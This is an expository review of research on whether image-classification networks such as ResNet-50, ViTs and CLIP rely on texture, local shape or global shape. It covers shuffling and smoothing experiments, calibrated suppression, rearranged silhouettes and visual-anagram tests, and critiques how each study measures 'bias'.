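A hypothetical network adds up points for each category. A cat's fur gives "cat" two points, and its outline gives one, so an ordinary photograph of a cat gives "cat" three points and every other category none. Without the fur, "cat" still has one point, and without the outline it still has two. The network answers "cat" in both cases, so removing either cue alone doesn't lower its accuracy. But if the cat has elephant skin, "elephant" gets two points and "cat" gets one, so the network always classifies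 such images by texture.

The reverse is possible too. A network might tell dogs from chairs by outline, and one breed of dog from another by coat. It would classify the cat with elephant skin as a cat, but would misclassify many of ImageNet's dogs if blurring hid their coats.

Jarvers and Neumann (2023), in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, describe experiments in which Malhotra and colleagues trained networks on invented figures that could be classified either by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one patch. When the researchers removed the other feature, the networks still did better than chance, so they had learned something about shape. When shape and the other feature indicated different classes, the networks always classified by the other feature. People who learned the same figures almost always used shape, except when the other feature was the colour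 of a large part of the figure.

### Shuffled, smoothed and greyscale photographs

Burgert and colleagues, who presented their study at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, used suppression to challenge the texture hypothesis. They took 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and altered them in four ways:

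- To suppress global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. Each square is about 75 pixels wide, so a cat's face may survive in one piece.
- To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
- To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, in which neighbours of a similar colour count more. Fur becomes smooth, but strong edges stay fairly sharp.
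- To suppress colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise as in the 2019 experiment. They then chose a category from an alphabetical grid of written names or clicked "not clear". The written names replaced the icons that Burgert and colleagues had objected to.

For the networks, the researchers added up the percentages of all the classes in a category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category got more than 50%. The results are relative accuracies:

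$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy on altered photographs}}{\text{accuracy on original photographs}}$$

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
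| ConvNeXt V2 (CNN) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Smoothing the texture lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth, while fine shuffling lowered it by almost three quarters. Fine shuffling also affected people most, though far less than it affected the ResNet-50, and CLIP's results were very close to people's. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mostly on local shape. They add that better training can greatly reduce this reliance, since the two ResNet-50s have the same design.

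Fine shuffling provides a good argument that the basic ResNet-50 does not recognise cats by fur alone. Shuffling preserves the fur texture within each square, so a network that relied only on fur should still recognise cats fairly well, but the basic ResNet-50 did not.

The same experiment also supports part of the texture hypothesis, that textures matter more than global shapes. The basic ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy from smoothing than from coarse shuffling, as did the other seven CNNs in the study except EfficientNet. Whether shape or texture appears to matter more therefore depends on which shuffling grid one compares with the smoothing filter.

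The 50% threshold made little difference to the order of the results. When the researchers instead took the category with the highest total, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.36 with local shape suppressed and 0.84 with texture suppressed. ConvNeXt V2's score with local shape suppressed rose from 0.65 to 0.75, almost level with people. So the gap between people and the best CNNs depends partly on the scoring rule, unlike the gap between people and the basic ResNet-50.

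A separate analysis used all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Average relative accuracy was 0.24 after fine shuffling and 0.62 after smoothing, and shuffling reduced accuracy more than smoothing did for 88% of the classes. Zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, which all have distinctive patterns, were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. Smoothing reduced accuracy by considerably more than the fifth seen with the 16 broad categories. This would be expected if texture helps mainly with finer distinctions, but the photographs also differed, because the earlier ones had been easy for a ResNet-50.

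### What else the manipulations change

Shuffling also creates straight edges where unrelated squares meet, unlike any in an ordinary photograph. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be due only to the unfamiliar look of the images, as with silhouettes and sketches.

Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the edges directly. They took thin strips, two pixels wide, from along the borders of the shuffled squares and laid them over the original photograph. The result had the grid lines of a shuffled picture, but everything else stayed in place. The table compares this with real shuffling:

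| Network | Grid | Lines only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 4 by 4 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 8 by 8 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 by 8 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 8 by 8 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

The researchers are right that the lines alone don't explain the whole loss, but for the basic ResNet-50, they seem to account for about two fifths of it with the 4 by 4 grid and about half with the 8 by 8 grid. The main experiment used a 6 by 6 grid, so the true effect of losing local shape is probably well below the headline 72%. However, the lines interrupt some contours, so a small part of their effect may itself be a loss of shape.

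The modern ResNet-50 was no more robust to the 8 by 8 lines than the basic one, but it was much more robust to the shuffling. Its training may have prepared it for misplaced squares, because the modern recipe includes photographs with rectangles erased or replaced by pieces of other photographs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test images could affect their results for ready-made networks.

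The squares are also small enough to damage features that a BagNet, which classifies images from small patches, could use. If its patches are 33 pixels wide, about 98% of the possible patch positions cross a border between the 37-pixel squares. These cuts may make a wheel unrecognizable but leave a patch of fur looking mostly like fur. So the large loss suggests that ResNet-50 uses local shapes, but it is little evidence of whether the network combines them into anything larger.

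By contrast, the filter removes too little texture. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by how much brightness varies within small windows and by how much fine detail an image contains. They measured shape by how well the edges in the altered image match those in the original. On a scale where the original is 1, bilateral filtering left texture at 0.52 and shape at 0.80, while fine shuffling left texture at 1.00 and shape at 0.18. The networks therefore still had about half of the texture available when they classified the smoothed photographs. It is unclear how much accuracy they would have lost if all of it had been removed.

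The researchers acknowledge that suppression reduces a cue without eliminating it, that the alterations can introduce artefacts, and that shape, texture and colour can't be fully separated. They chose the bilateral filter because it offered the best compromise between removing texture and preserving shape. The filter is a sensible choice for showing that a loss is due to texture, but a poor one for comparing the size of that loss with the loss from shuffling.

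Comparisons between observers are safer because people and networks were tested on the same alterations. After fine shuffling, people kept 76% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 kept 28%, so the network was clearly more sensitive to that change, regardless of what information the shuffling removed.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also ran suppression tests on ResNet-50s trained for other kinds of images. They used five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. To compare collections with different numbers of categories, they subtracted the accuracy expected from guessing:

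$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A network that is only guessing therefore scores 0. With 16 equally common categories, guessing is right 6.25% of the time, so a fall in accuracy from 95% to 50% gives a score of (50 − 6.25)/(95 − 6.25), or 0.49.

For everyday photographs, shuffling again reduced performance the most. The networks for medical images depended more on colour, though the results varied a lot between datasets. Smoothing hurt the networks for satellite images much more than the others, which makes sense because fields and residential areas often look like repeating patterns from above.

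The same filter may remove more useful detail from a satellite image than from a photograph of a cat, so these differences do not come purely from the networks. But the basic design was the same throughout, so the cues a CNN relies on evidently depend a good deal on what it has to classify.

### Matching the damage

In July 2026, Jiang, Luo and colleagues disputed the comparison between shape and texture in a reply, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They point out that a network can lose a lot of accuracy either because it depends heavily on the altered cue or because the alteration destroys much of the information that identifies the category. Losses from shuffling and smoothing can be compared only if both destroy about the same amount of that information.

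The measurements that Burgert and colleagues used to check their alterations don't solve this. When Jiang and colleagues moved a photograph five pixels sideways, the shape scores dropped sharply because the edges no longer lined up with those in the original, but the object was as recognisable as before.

They therefore devised the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much an alteration blurs the differences between categories. A fixed program, rather than a trained network, first divides each image into 21 overlapping regions of three sizes and records how strong the coarse and fine patterns are in each region and colour channel. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered photographs. These combinations place every image, altered or not, at a point in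 the same space, which has up to 15 dimensions.

Within that space, two sums describe how well the categories are separated:

$$S_B = \sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the point for image *i*, $\mu_k$ is the average of category *k*, $n_k$ is the number of images in it, and μ is the average of all images. $S_B$ is large when the categories are far apart, and $S_W$ is large when the images within each category are spread out. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the index is

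$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

Suppose $S_B$ is 900 and $S_W$ is 300 for the original photographs, so *J* is 3. If blurring changes these values to 400 and 200, *J* falls to 2 and the SDI is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. An SDI of 0 means the categories are as well separated as they were in the original photographs.

Jiang and colleagues built a set of 800 photographs following Burgert and colleagues' procedure. They suppressed texture with Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels regardless of colour, and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly. They applied both at many strengths, calculated the SDI at each, and compared networks at similar SDI values. All five CNNs, including ResNet-50, kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape,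 at least under these two alterations.

### Why the result reversed

The matching may not be what reversed the result, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both alterations. Before any matching, they had tested one typical strength of each, with these results:

| Network | Accuracy kept under blur | Accuracy kept under distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% |
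| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% |
| Inception v3 | 67% | 70% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% |

Before matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more from blur, though MobileNetV4 did so by only about one point. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet. It may have widened the gap for the others, but it can't be why ResNet-50 went from losing mostly through shape suppression to losing mostly through texture suppression.

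Most of that change came from the new shape test. ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy after fine shuffling but 72% under distortion, a difference of 44 points. In the texture tests, it kept 80% after bilateral filtering and 64% after blurring, a difference of 16 points. Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur, together with a version of shuffling that rotates each square in place, and found patterns similar to those in their main tests. This also suggests that replacing the cut-up squares made the biggest difference.

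Distortion and shuffling damage different things. Grid distortion may leave local shape largely intact, because bending a photograph changes an animal's proportions but usually leaves an ear recognisable, though crooked. Jiang and colleagues report that distortion reduced one of the shape scores to 0.015. That score compares edges position by position, and their own example of the shifted photograph shows that it can fall steeply when edges have only moved, so a score this low need not mean that the shapes were destroyed.

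Blur removes small contours, such as whiskers and the rim of an eye, along with the texture of the fur, so the same shape score fell to 0.57 under blur. A CNN that relied on small local shapes would also lose accuracy under blur. The results of both studies would therefore fit a network that uses fine detail and medium-sized parts but depends little on how the parts are arranged.

The SDI also needs checking, because Jiang and colleagues fitted the space to the same 800 photographs that provided the clean value, after reducing each photograph to as many as 512 measurements. With so many measurements and so few photographs, the method can separate the categories partly by coincidence. An alteration could then appear to destroy information about the category when it has only disrupted these coincidences by shifting the measurements. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends,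 but they would not remove this problem if they used the same space. Fitting the space to one set of photographs and testing it on another would remove it.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, photographs and measurements they chose. The most useful next step would be to calculate the SDI for the original shuffling and bilateral filtering, because that would change only the matching.

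Even with perfect matching, it would be unclear what reliance means. Suppose texture carries most of the information about categories in ordinary photographs. A network would then lose far more accuracy if all the texture were removed than if all the shape were, and in everyday terms it relies on texture. Matching deliberately removes that difference. A matched test compares the accuracy lost when equal amounts of information are removed, which is closer to measuring whether the network makes better use of one cue than the other.

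Jiang and colleagues also compared the CNNs with five vision transformers, and here they tested both groups with the same alterations. The transformers kept more accuracy under most levels of blur and under strong distortion. They then used each network's activity to predict the brain responses of eight people who had viewed photographs in a scanner. Blurring or distorting the photographs given to the network made these predictions worse, but less so for the transformers. The networks also differed in their training, so the transformer design may not explain these results.

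### Striped squares and dotted circles

Kayyam criticises cue-conflict images for having texture in the background, and suppression for leaving some of the cue behind. His 2026 ICML position paper instead uses pictures simple enough to control completely. Each is 28 by 28 pixels and shows either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. Shape and texture always agree during training, so a network can solve the task perfectly using either one.

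Kayyam trained four kinds of network from scratch, ten times each, on 5,000 of these pictures. They were an ordinary CNN, a sparse CNN that keeps only some of its activity, a vision transformer, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no small filters because every unit receives input from the whole layer before it.

He then tested them on new pictures of the same kind, on pictures with the textures swapped, on texture alone, and on shape alone. The networks were nearly perfect when the cues agreed. When the textures were swapped, they classified by texture, and they also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. In this experiment, the cue the networks preferred was therefore also the one they relied on more. The sparse CNN used shape more than the others did, but not on textured versions of two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

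Kayyam argues from this that texture bias comes from the design of CNNs, because small filters favour local patterns and pooling discards the exact positions of parts. *Position* calls the bias "fundamentally rooted in architectural inductive biases rather than data or optimization alone". On this view, more data or better training will not solve the problem, so engineers need designs that combine information across the whole image, for example with feedback between layers.

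The experiment supports this argument less than it seems to, because the MLP has no convolution or pooling. Kayyam notes that any reliance on texture in an MLP must come from the data. He describes the preference for texture as a general result of the comparison, with only the sparse CNN as a partial exception. If the MLP and the transformer also followed texture, small convolutional filters cannot be necessary for the effect. The cause could be the pictures or something that all these networks have in common.

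The pictures are a likely cause. Stripes and dots differ all over the object, so a network can tell them apart from a few pixels almost anywhere inside it. A small square and a small circle differ mainly at the corners, which vary in size and position. The test with texture alone also filled the whole picture with the pattern, so it showed more texture than the training images did. A fairer test would vary how hard each cue is, for instance with two very similar textures and two very different shapes. If the CNN still followed texture while the MLP switched to shape, that would be good evidence for Kayyam's explanation.

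In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied how easily a network could extract each feature, which they call availability. They distinguish this from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature predicts the label. In their first experiments, each input was a list of 100 numbers that contained two hidden features, and they made one feature more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, fully connected networks preferred the more available one. If it was available enough, they could prefer it even when it was less predictive.

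These networks had no filters, and their inputs were not images. Purely linear networks showed relatively little of this preference, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced it, and more layers made it stronger. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues then gave a ResNet-18 pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger object, and if the size difference was large enough, it did so even when the smaller object predicted the label more reliably.

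Kayyam's claim could therefore be right in a broader form, which is that deep networks in general rely on whatever feature is easiest to extract. In many images, that is texture. He accepts that networks tend to rely on easy features, but attributes this to a network's design, training goal and learning method together. This is a more modest claim than attributing it to convolution, and it allows for the training data to determine which feature is easiest. It is also consistent with Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's finding that CNNs can learn shape as easily as texture when only one of them predicts the label.

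### Different meanings of "bias"

Some of these studies appear to contradict each other mainly because they use "bias" differently. Geirhos and colleagues mean a preference for one cue when shape and texture conflict, while Burgert and colleagues mean reliance on a cue in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues used no conflict images in their experiment, so their results can be correct even though ResNet-50 classifies most cue-conflict images by texture. They also dispute whether cue-conflict images measure preference fairly, which is a disagreement about fact rather than about the meaning of "bias".

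The word "inherent" causes further confusion, because Burgert and colleagues reject an inherent texture bias, but Geirhos and colleagues had blamed ImageNet, not the design of CNNs. Burgert and colleagues do have a factual disagreement with Kayyam about whether the bias is inherent. The two ResNet-50s with different training, and the networks for satellite images, are evidence that how much a network relies on a cue can change a great deal without a new design. Kayyam replies that better training changes a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism. Testing this would require defining the mechanism and measuring it separately from the network's answers.

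Researchers also disagree about what counts as shape. Burgert and colleagues say a network that recognises a car by its wheel is using shape. Kayyam argues that such fragments can't substitute for global shape, so both sides could cite the same network as an example.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues use yet another definition. They compare a network with the best possible classifier for the same data:

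$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{network}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

By this standard, a network that uses texture heavily is not biased if texture is the more reliable cue. Doshi and colleagues similarly hold that a good vision system should use both cues when they help. Applying the definition to ImageNet would require knowing how well an ideal classifier could do with each cue, which is much harder to determine for photographs than for two hidden numbers.

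The main factual dispute about reliance is whether losing texture or losing local shape harms an ordinary CNN's performance more when the damage to each is equal. Neither study settles this, because Burgert and colleagues did not equalise the damage and Jiang and colleagues used a distortion that may spare local shape. Running cue-removal and cue-conflict tests on the same trained networks would also help. Burgert and colleagues trained their basic ResNet-50 on crops covering at least 30% of each photograph, instead of the usual minimum of 8%, and larger crops are known to raise shape bias. Their network might therefore have given more shape answers on the 2019 images than the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues tested.

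## Whether a shape answer means the network uses the whole shape

A cue-conflict image of a car with elephant skin still has wheels. If a network answers "car", it may have recognised the overall form of a car, or only a wheel. The shape-bias score counts the answer as shape in either case. Style transfer preserves inner contours as well as the outline, so many of the 2019 images probably contain some local contour that is enough to identify the object.

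To test whether a network uses the whole shape or only local parts of it, an experimenter can rearrange an object's parts, or keep the arrangement and change the contours locally. A network that uses the whole shape should do badly when the parts are rearranged and well when only the local contours change.

### Retextured objects, glass figurines and outlines

Nicholas Baker and three colleagues describe five similar experiments in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. In the first, they filled each of 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, with the surface of something else. For example, a teapot got the texture of a golf ball, and a camel got zebra stripes. VGG-19 could assign each image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

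VGG-19's first answer matched the shape for five of the 40 images and the texture for four. The usual formula gives a shape bias of 56%, but that figure is based on only those nine images. For the other 31, the network named something else, such as "hatchet" for an airplane with otter fur. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, summarises this experiment as showing that the networks classified by texture. That overstates the result, because VGG-19 usually named neither the shape nor the texture.

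The results differed sharply between the two kinds of object:

| VGG-19 on retextured silhouettes | Manufactured objects (20) | Animals (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape label among the top five | 7 | 1 |
| Texture label among the top five | 3 | 4 |
| Average probability of the shape label | 17.9% | 1.8% |
| Average probability of the texture label | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Shape label more probable than texture label | 14 | 3 |

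Baker and colleagues considered three possible explanations for the difference between manufactured objects and animals. Training may teach a network to give texture less weight for manufactured objects, since sofas, for example, come in many fabrics while leopards have one kind of fur. Another is that an animal's outline changes whenever it moves. Or the network may use only local contours, which identify many manufactured objects but differ little from one animal to another. The later experiments led them to the third explanation.

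In the second experiment, AlexNet and VGG-19 classified photographs of 20 glass figurines. Neither network's top answer was right for any of them, and their answers included "can opener" for a polar bear and "web site" for a goose. VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for a shark and a grand piano. It still did well on the piano when the researchers covered or blurred the keys, so it wasn't relying on them. But it failed on five other glass pianos with nearly the same overall shape, which means it had probably used some other local detail of the first one.

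The third experiment used 40 outline drawings, all of which people named easily. Again, neither network ranked the correct class first for any drawing, and its average rank was 328th. VGG-19 ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of them, probably because a photograph of an envelope can also show thin black lines on white.

It's hard to conclude much about shape from the outlines. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, a system could use the edges of real surfaces and still be unable to interpret a line drawing. Answers such as "hook" and "safety pin" suggest that VGG-19 may have treated the line as the object, when the object was the area inside it. This would be a failure to separate figure from background, which could occur even in a network that represents shapes well.

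### Silhouettes with their parts rearranged

The last experiment avoids much of this difficulty. It started from black silhouettes that the networks had already classified correctly, so they could evidently classify that kind of picture. The researchers then made two altered versions of each silhouette. One rearranged the object's parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. The other kept the overall shape and changed the contour locally.

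The networks gave the rearranged silhouettes the same labels as the intact ones, while human accuracy fell to 28%. Lab Manager's *Can Artificial Intelligence Tell a Polar Bear from a Can Opener?* reports that the ten students who took part identified 92% of the intact silhouettes and 23% of the rearranged ones when they had one second to look. With unlimited time, they identified 97% and 37%. The local changes eliminated the networks' correct answers but caused people no difficulty.

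The rearranged silhouettes give stronger evidence than the locally altered contours. A scrambled silhouette is at least as unfamiliar as an intact one, so unfamiliarity cannot explain why the networks kept giving the same answers. The results from the altered contours are harder to interpret, because changes along the whole outline may disrupt a network's early filters for reasons unrelated to how it represents shape.

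Selecting silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly can also bias the sample. If CNNs do rely on local contours, the silhouettes they classify correctly will mostly show objects with a distinctive local contour. The experiment shows that local contours are enough to classify those objects. It doesn't establish the paper's broader conclusion that CNNs have no access to global shape, which is also based on just two networks, from 2012 and 2014.

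In 2022, Baker and James Elder tested a gentler alteration. They cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the lower half from left to right and rejoined the halves, so that an animal's head might point one way and its legs the other. This preserved almost every contour. It made recognition harder for people but not for the CNNs. *Study* (2022), York University's press release for the paper, describes the networks as taking "shortcuts" and warns that these could be dangerous in real applications.

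Doshi and colleagues point out two limits of the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical object changes nothing, and a plain black figure can hide subtle differences in how parts fit together. The flipped silhouettes also keep the vertical order of the parts, with the head still above the legs. A network that uses this order but ignores which way each half faces would wrongly appear to ignore the arrangement of parts altogether.

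### Ignoring style without using the layout

The 2018 experiments used AlexNet and VGG-19, which had ordinary training. Baker and Elder also tested networks with training or designs meant to be more brain-like, but these changes did not make the networks use the arrangement of parts. Stylised training had raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81%. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) questioned whether such a result shows that a network uses the whole shape. They define global structure as the arrangement of an object's local components, and a network could learn to disregard a painted surface without learning anything about that arrangement.

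The test used texture synthesis, which matches an image's texture statistics but does not preserve its layout. The altered photographs therefore kept their local patterns, but the objects in them were no longer intact. Networks that did well on cue-conflict images did not do well at telling intact layouts from disrupted ones. Training on stylised images had taught networks to ignore style, but their shape answers still came mainly from local detail.

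Texture synthesis can move an eye or a whole wheel while leaving it intact, which is useful here because the test is meant to preserve the parts. But it destroys more of the layout in some photographs than in others, and a cleaner test would control exactly which pieces move.

### Two objects from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues did this with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces in two arrangements. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Every piece appears once in each picture, so a network cannot identify the animal from any single piece.

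They made the pairs with a diffusion model. At each step of removing noise from the picture, the program estimates the noise twice. The first estimate treats the picture as a wolf. For the second, the program rearranges the 16 squares and treats the result as an elephant. It then puts the squares of the second estimate back in their original places and adds the two:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon^{(1)} + \Pi^{-1}\left(\epsilon^{(2)}\right)$$

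Here $\epsilon^{(1)}$ and $\epsilon^{(2)}$ are the two estimates, and $\Pi^{-1}$ undoes the rearrangement. Removing this combined noise makes the picture look more like a wolf with its pieces in one order and more like an elephant with them in the other. The finished pictures are 256 pixels wide, with pieces of 64 by 64 pixels. The captions specified a painting in simple black paint on a grey background, so that colour and surface would reveal little.

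The set covers nine categories. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly, and its configural shape score (CSS) is the share of pairs for which it does:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{(1)} = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } \hat{y}_i^{(2)} = y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

In this formula, *N* is the number of pairs, *y* is the correct category, and $\hat{y}$ is the network's answer. The bracket is 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. A network that answers "wolf" to both pictures in a wolf-and-elephant pair gets one picture right but scores 0 for the pair. Random guessing gets both answers right for 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%, but gives a shape bias of about 50%.

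The researchers tested 86 trained models. The best came close to the human score, and others did little better than guessing:

| Model | Training | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | ImageNet labels | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | ImageNet labels | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | image labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 61.1% |
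| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | captioned images | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | captioned images | 77.8% |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions of ViT-B/16. They have essentially the same design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% when trained with labels and 75.0% for SigLIP), but one recognised more than three times as many pairs as the other. A transformer's ability to relate distant patches is therefore not enough without training that makes use of it.

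All the scores in the table are multiples of 1/72, apart from rounding, so each probably comes from 72 pairs. If so, ResNet-50 solved 12 pairs, the ViT trained with labels solved 17, and SigLIP solved 56. The difference between ResNet-50 and the ViT is too small to rank them with confidence. But ResNet-50 did much better than guessing, which would solve one pair, so the claim that CNNs have no access to the arrangement of parts looks too strong.

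### Higher shape bias without a higher configural score

Across all the models, shape bias and CSS had a correlation of 0.64, so either score accounts for about 41% (0.64²) of the variation in the other. Networks that follow shape in conflict images tend to be better at recognising anagrams, but many do much better on one test than the other.

Doshi and colleagues then looked at training on stylised images, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer. All three methods increased shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on CSS. In adversarial training, stronger alterations to the training images produced higher shape bias, while CSS stayed about the same.

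The extra shape answers from these networks evidently did not come from greater sensitivity to how the parts fit together. They could have come from relying more on local contours, or just from weaker responses to texture. With so few pairs, a gain of a few points in CSS would be hard to detect, but a change about as large as the rise in shape bias would have been clear.

The same doubt applies to newer methods that report high shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training that imitates the development of human eyesight, using collections of 0.28 and 1.5 million images. This training brought shape bias close to the human range, but the cue-conflict result can't show whether such a network would also recognise both pictures in an anagram.

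CSS may also reflect familiarity with the style of the images, because a model has to recognise a black painting on grey before it can get credit for using the arrangement. Models trained on large web collections have probably seen many more paintings than ResNet-50 has, which may account for part of their advantage. Testing every model on pictures in the same painted style, but without the anagram constraint, would show how much of the difference comes from style alone.

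### How far apart the pieces can be

A network might solve an anagram without using the whole object if the details where two pieces meet are informative enough. Doshi and colleagues tested this with the three BagNets, whose patches can straddle a border between pieces but are at most 33 pixels wide, about half the width of a piece. All three scored close to chance, so fine detail along the borders is not enough to solve the anagrams.

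A network might answer correctly by using more than a border but less than the whole object. Two or three neighbouring pieces could form a recognisable head, and a network that combined information over 130 pixels might not need the rest of the body. A high CSS therefore shows that a network uses relations over a fairly wide area, but not necessarily over the entire shape.

Doshi and colleagues looked for these wider relations inside DINOv2, a transformer that divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and lets each patch draw information from any other in every block. They restricted this exchange in one block at a time. CSS dropped sharply when patches could draw only on others within one or two steps, most of all in the middle blocks, but barely changed when patches could draw only on those further away. The ViT with the lower CSS depended less on distant patches.

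The comparison is uneven because the two restrictions remove different amounts of information. If the distance limit is two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, each patch has at most 13 of the 256 positions within reach, including its own. The first restriction therefore removes about 95% of the available information, and the second only about 5%. Some of the damage from the first may come from having so few patches left, regardless of where they are. Letting each patch draw on 13 randomly chosen distant patches would be a fairer test of distance.

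A second analysis did not involve any restriction. The researchers measured how similar a model's internal activity was for three kinds of picture pair, with 60 pairs of each:

- the same pieces forming different categories, as in an anagram
- different pieces forming different categories
- different pieces forming the same category, such as two wolves

In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces were the most similar in every layer. EVA-CLIP's early layers showed the same pattern, but by the late layers two different wolves were more similar than a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. Across all the models, a higher CSS went with a stronger effect of category in the final layer (r = 0.80) and a weaker effect of shared pieces (r = −0.70). This held even among DINOv2 models, which never saw category labels in training, so a classifier's output labels alone cannot explain it.

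### Unfamiliar images or missing shape knowledge

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much larger comparison of people and networks in *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they tested more than 200 networks with varied designs and training, using altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some were solid black silhouettes, while others showed an isolated texture, such as fur with no visible outline, or rows of small objects filling the frame.

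When recognition depended on the silhouette alone, the networks consistently did worse than people. None of them fully reproduced the human pattern across all conditions. According to the news report, this is because networks rely on local details and textures, while people prioritize the overall form.

A poor score on silhouettes could have that cause, but, as with the 2019 silhouettes, the pictures may be too unlike the training images. The *iScience* study also tested isolated textures, which are unusual pictures too. A network that classifies those as well as people do, and fails only on silhouettes, has a more specific problem than unfamiliarity. The study's rows of small objects are harder to interpret because they remove the large outline but each small object still has its own, much like the bottles and clocks used as textures in 2019.

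The silhouette results need not conflict with the near-human scores on anagrams. The anagrams contain inner lines and shading as well as an outline, so a model may be able to relate an eye to an ear in them even if it can't identify a solid black figure.

Cutler and colleagues also point out that inner contours, shading and the shadows on an object's own surface convey information about its shape that the outline leaves out, especially when the object is seen from an unusual angle. A mug viewed from directly above, for example, has a nearly circular outline. To study these cues, they generated 120,000 retextured images of three-dimensional models from many viewpoints.

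Without the three-dimensional cues, five leading networks named the shape in 35% of the images on average and the texture in 27%. This is a shape bias of about 56%, so the networks slightly favoured shape on a black background. People who had been told to go by shape identified it in 87% of trials, more often than the networks named either cue. Cutler and colleagues note that the instructions differed, but a preference for texture cannot explain why the networks named neither cue in about 39% of images. The networks were also worse at recognising the objects at all. As the study's title indicates, adding the three-dimensional cues affected people and networks differently, so a ranking based on plain outlines may not hold for solid-looking objects.

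One way to deal with unfamiliarity is to train the models on the new kind of image, as *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) did with outlines broken into fragments. The researchers redrew 48 objects from 12 categories either as dots or as short line segments. Each version had 432 pictures, nine per object, with different amounts of the outline missing. Fifty people and more than 1,000 models sorted the pictures into the 12 categories.

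People stayed highly accurate even when the outline was badly broken up, but most models performed near chance unless they had trained on very large amounts of data. For some models, the researchers used ImageNet's own labels. They also fitted a decoder, a new final step that turns a model's activity into one of the 12 answers, using fragmented versions of 120 other photographs. The decoder therefore had some experience with fragments, which makes unfamiliarity a less convincing explanation for the failures. It doesn't rule unfamiliarity out, because ten photographs per category are few and the rest of the model had still not trained on such pictures.

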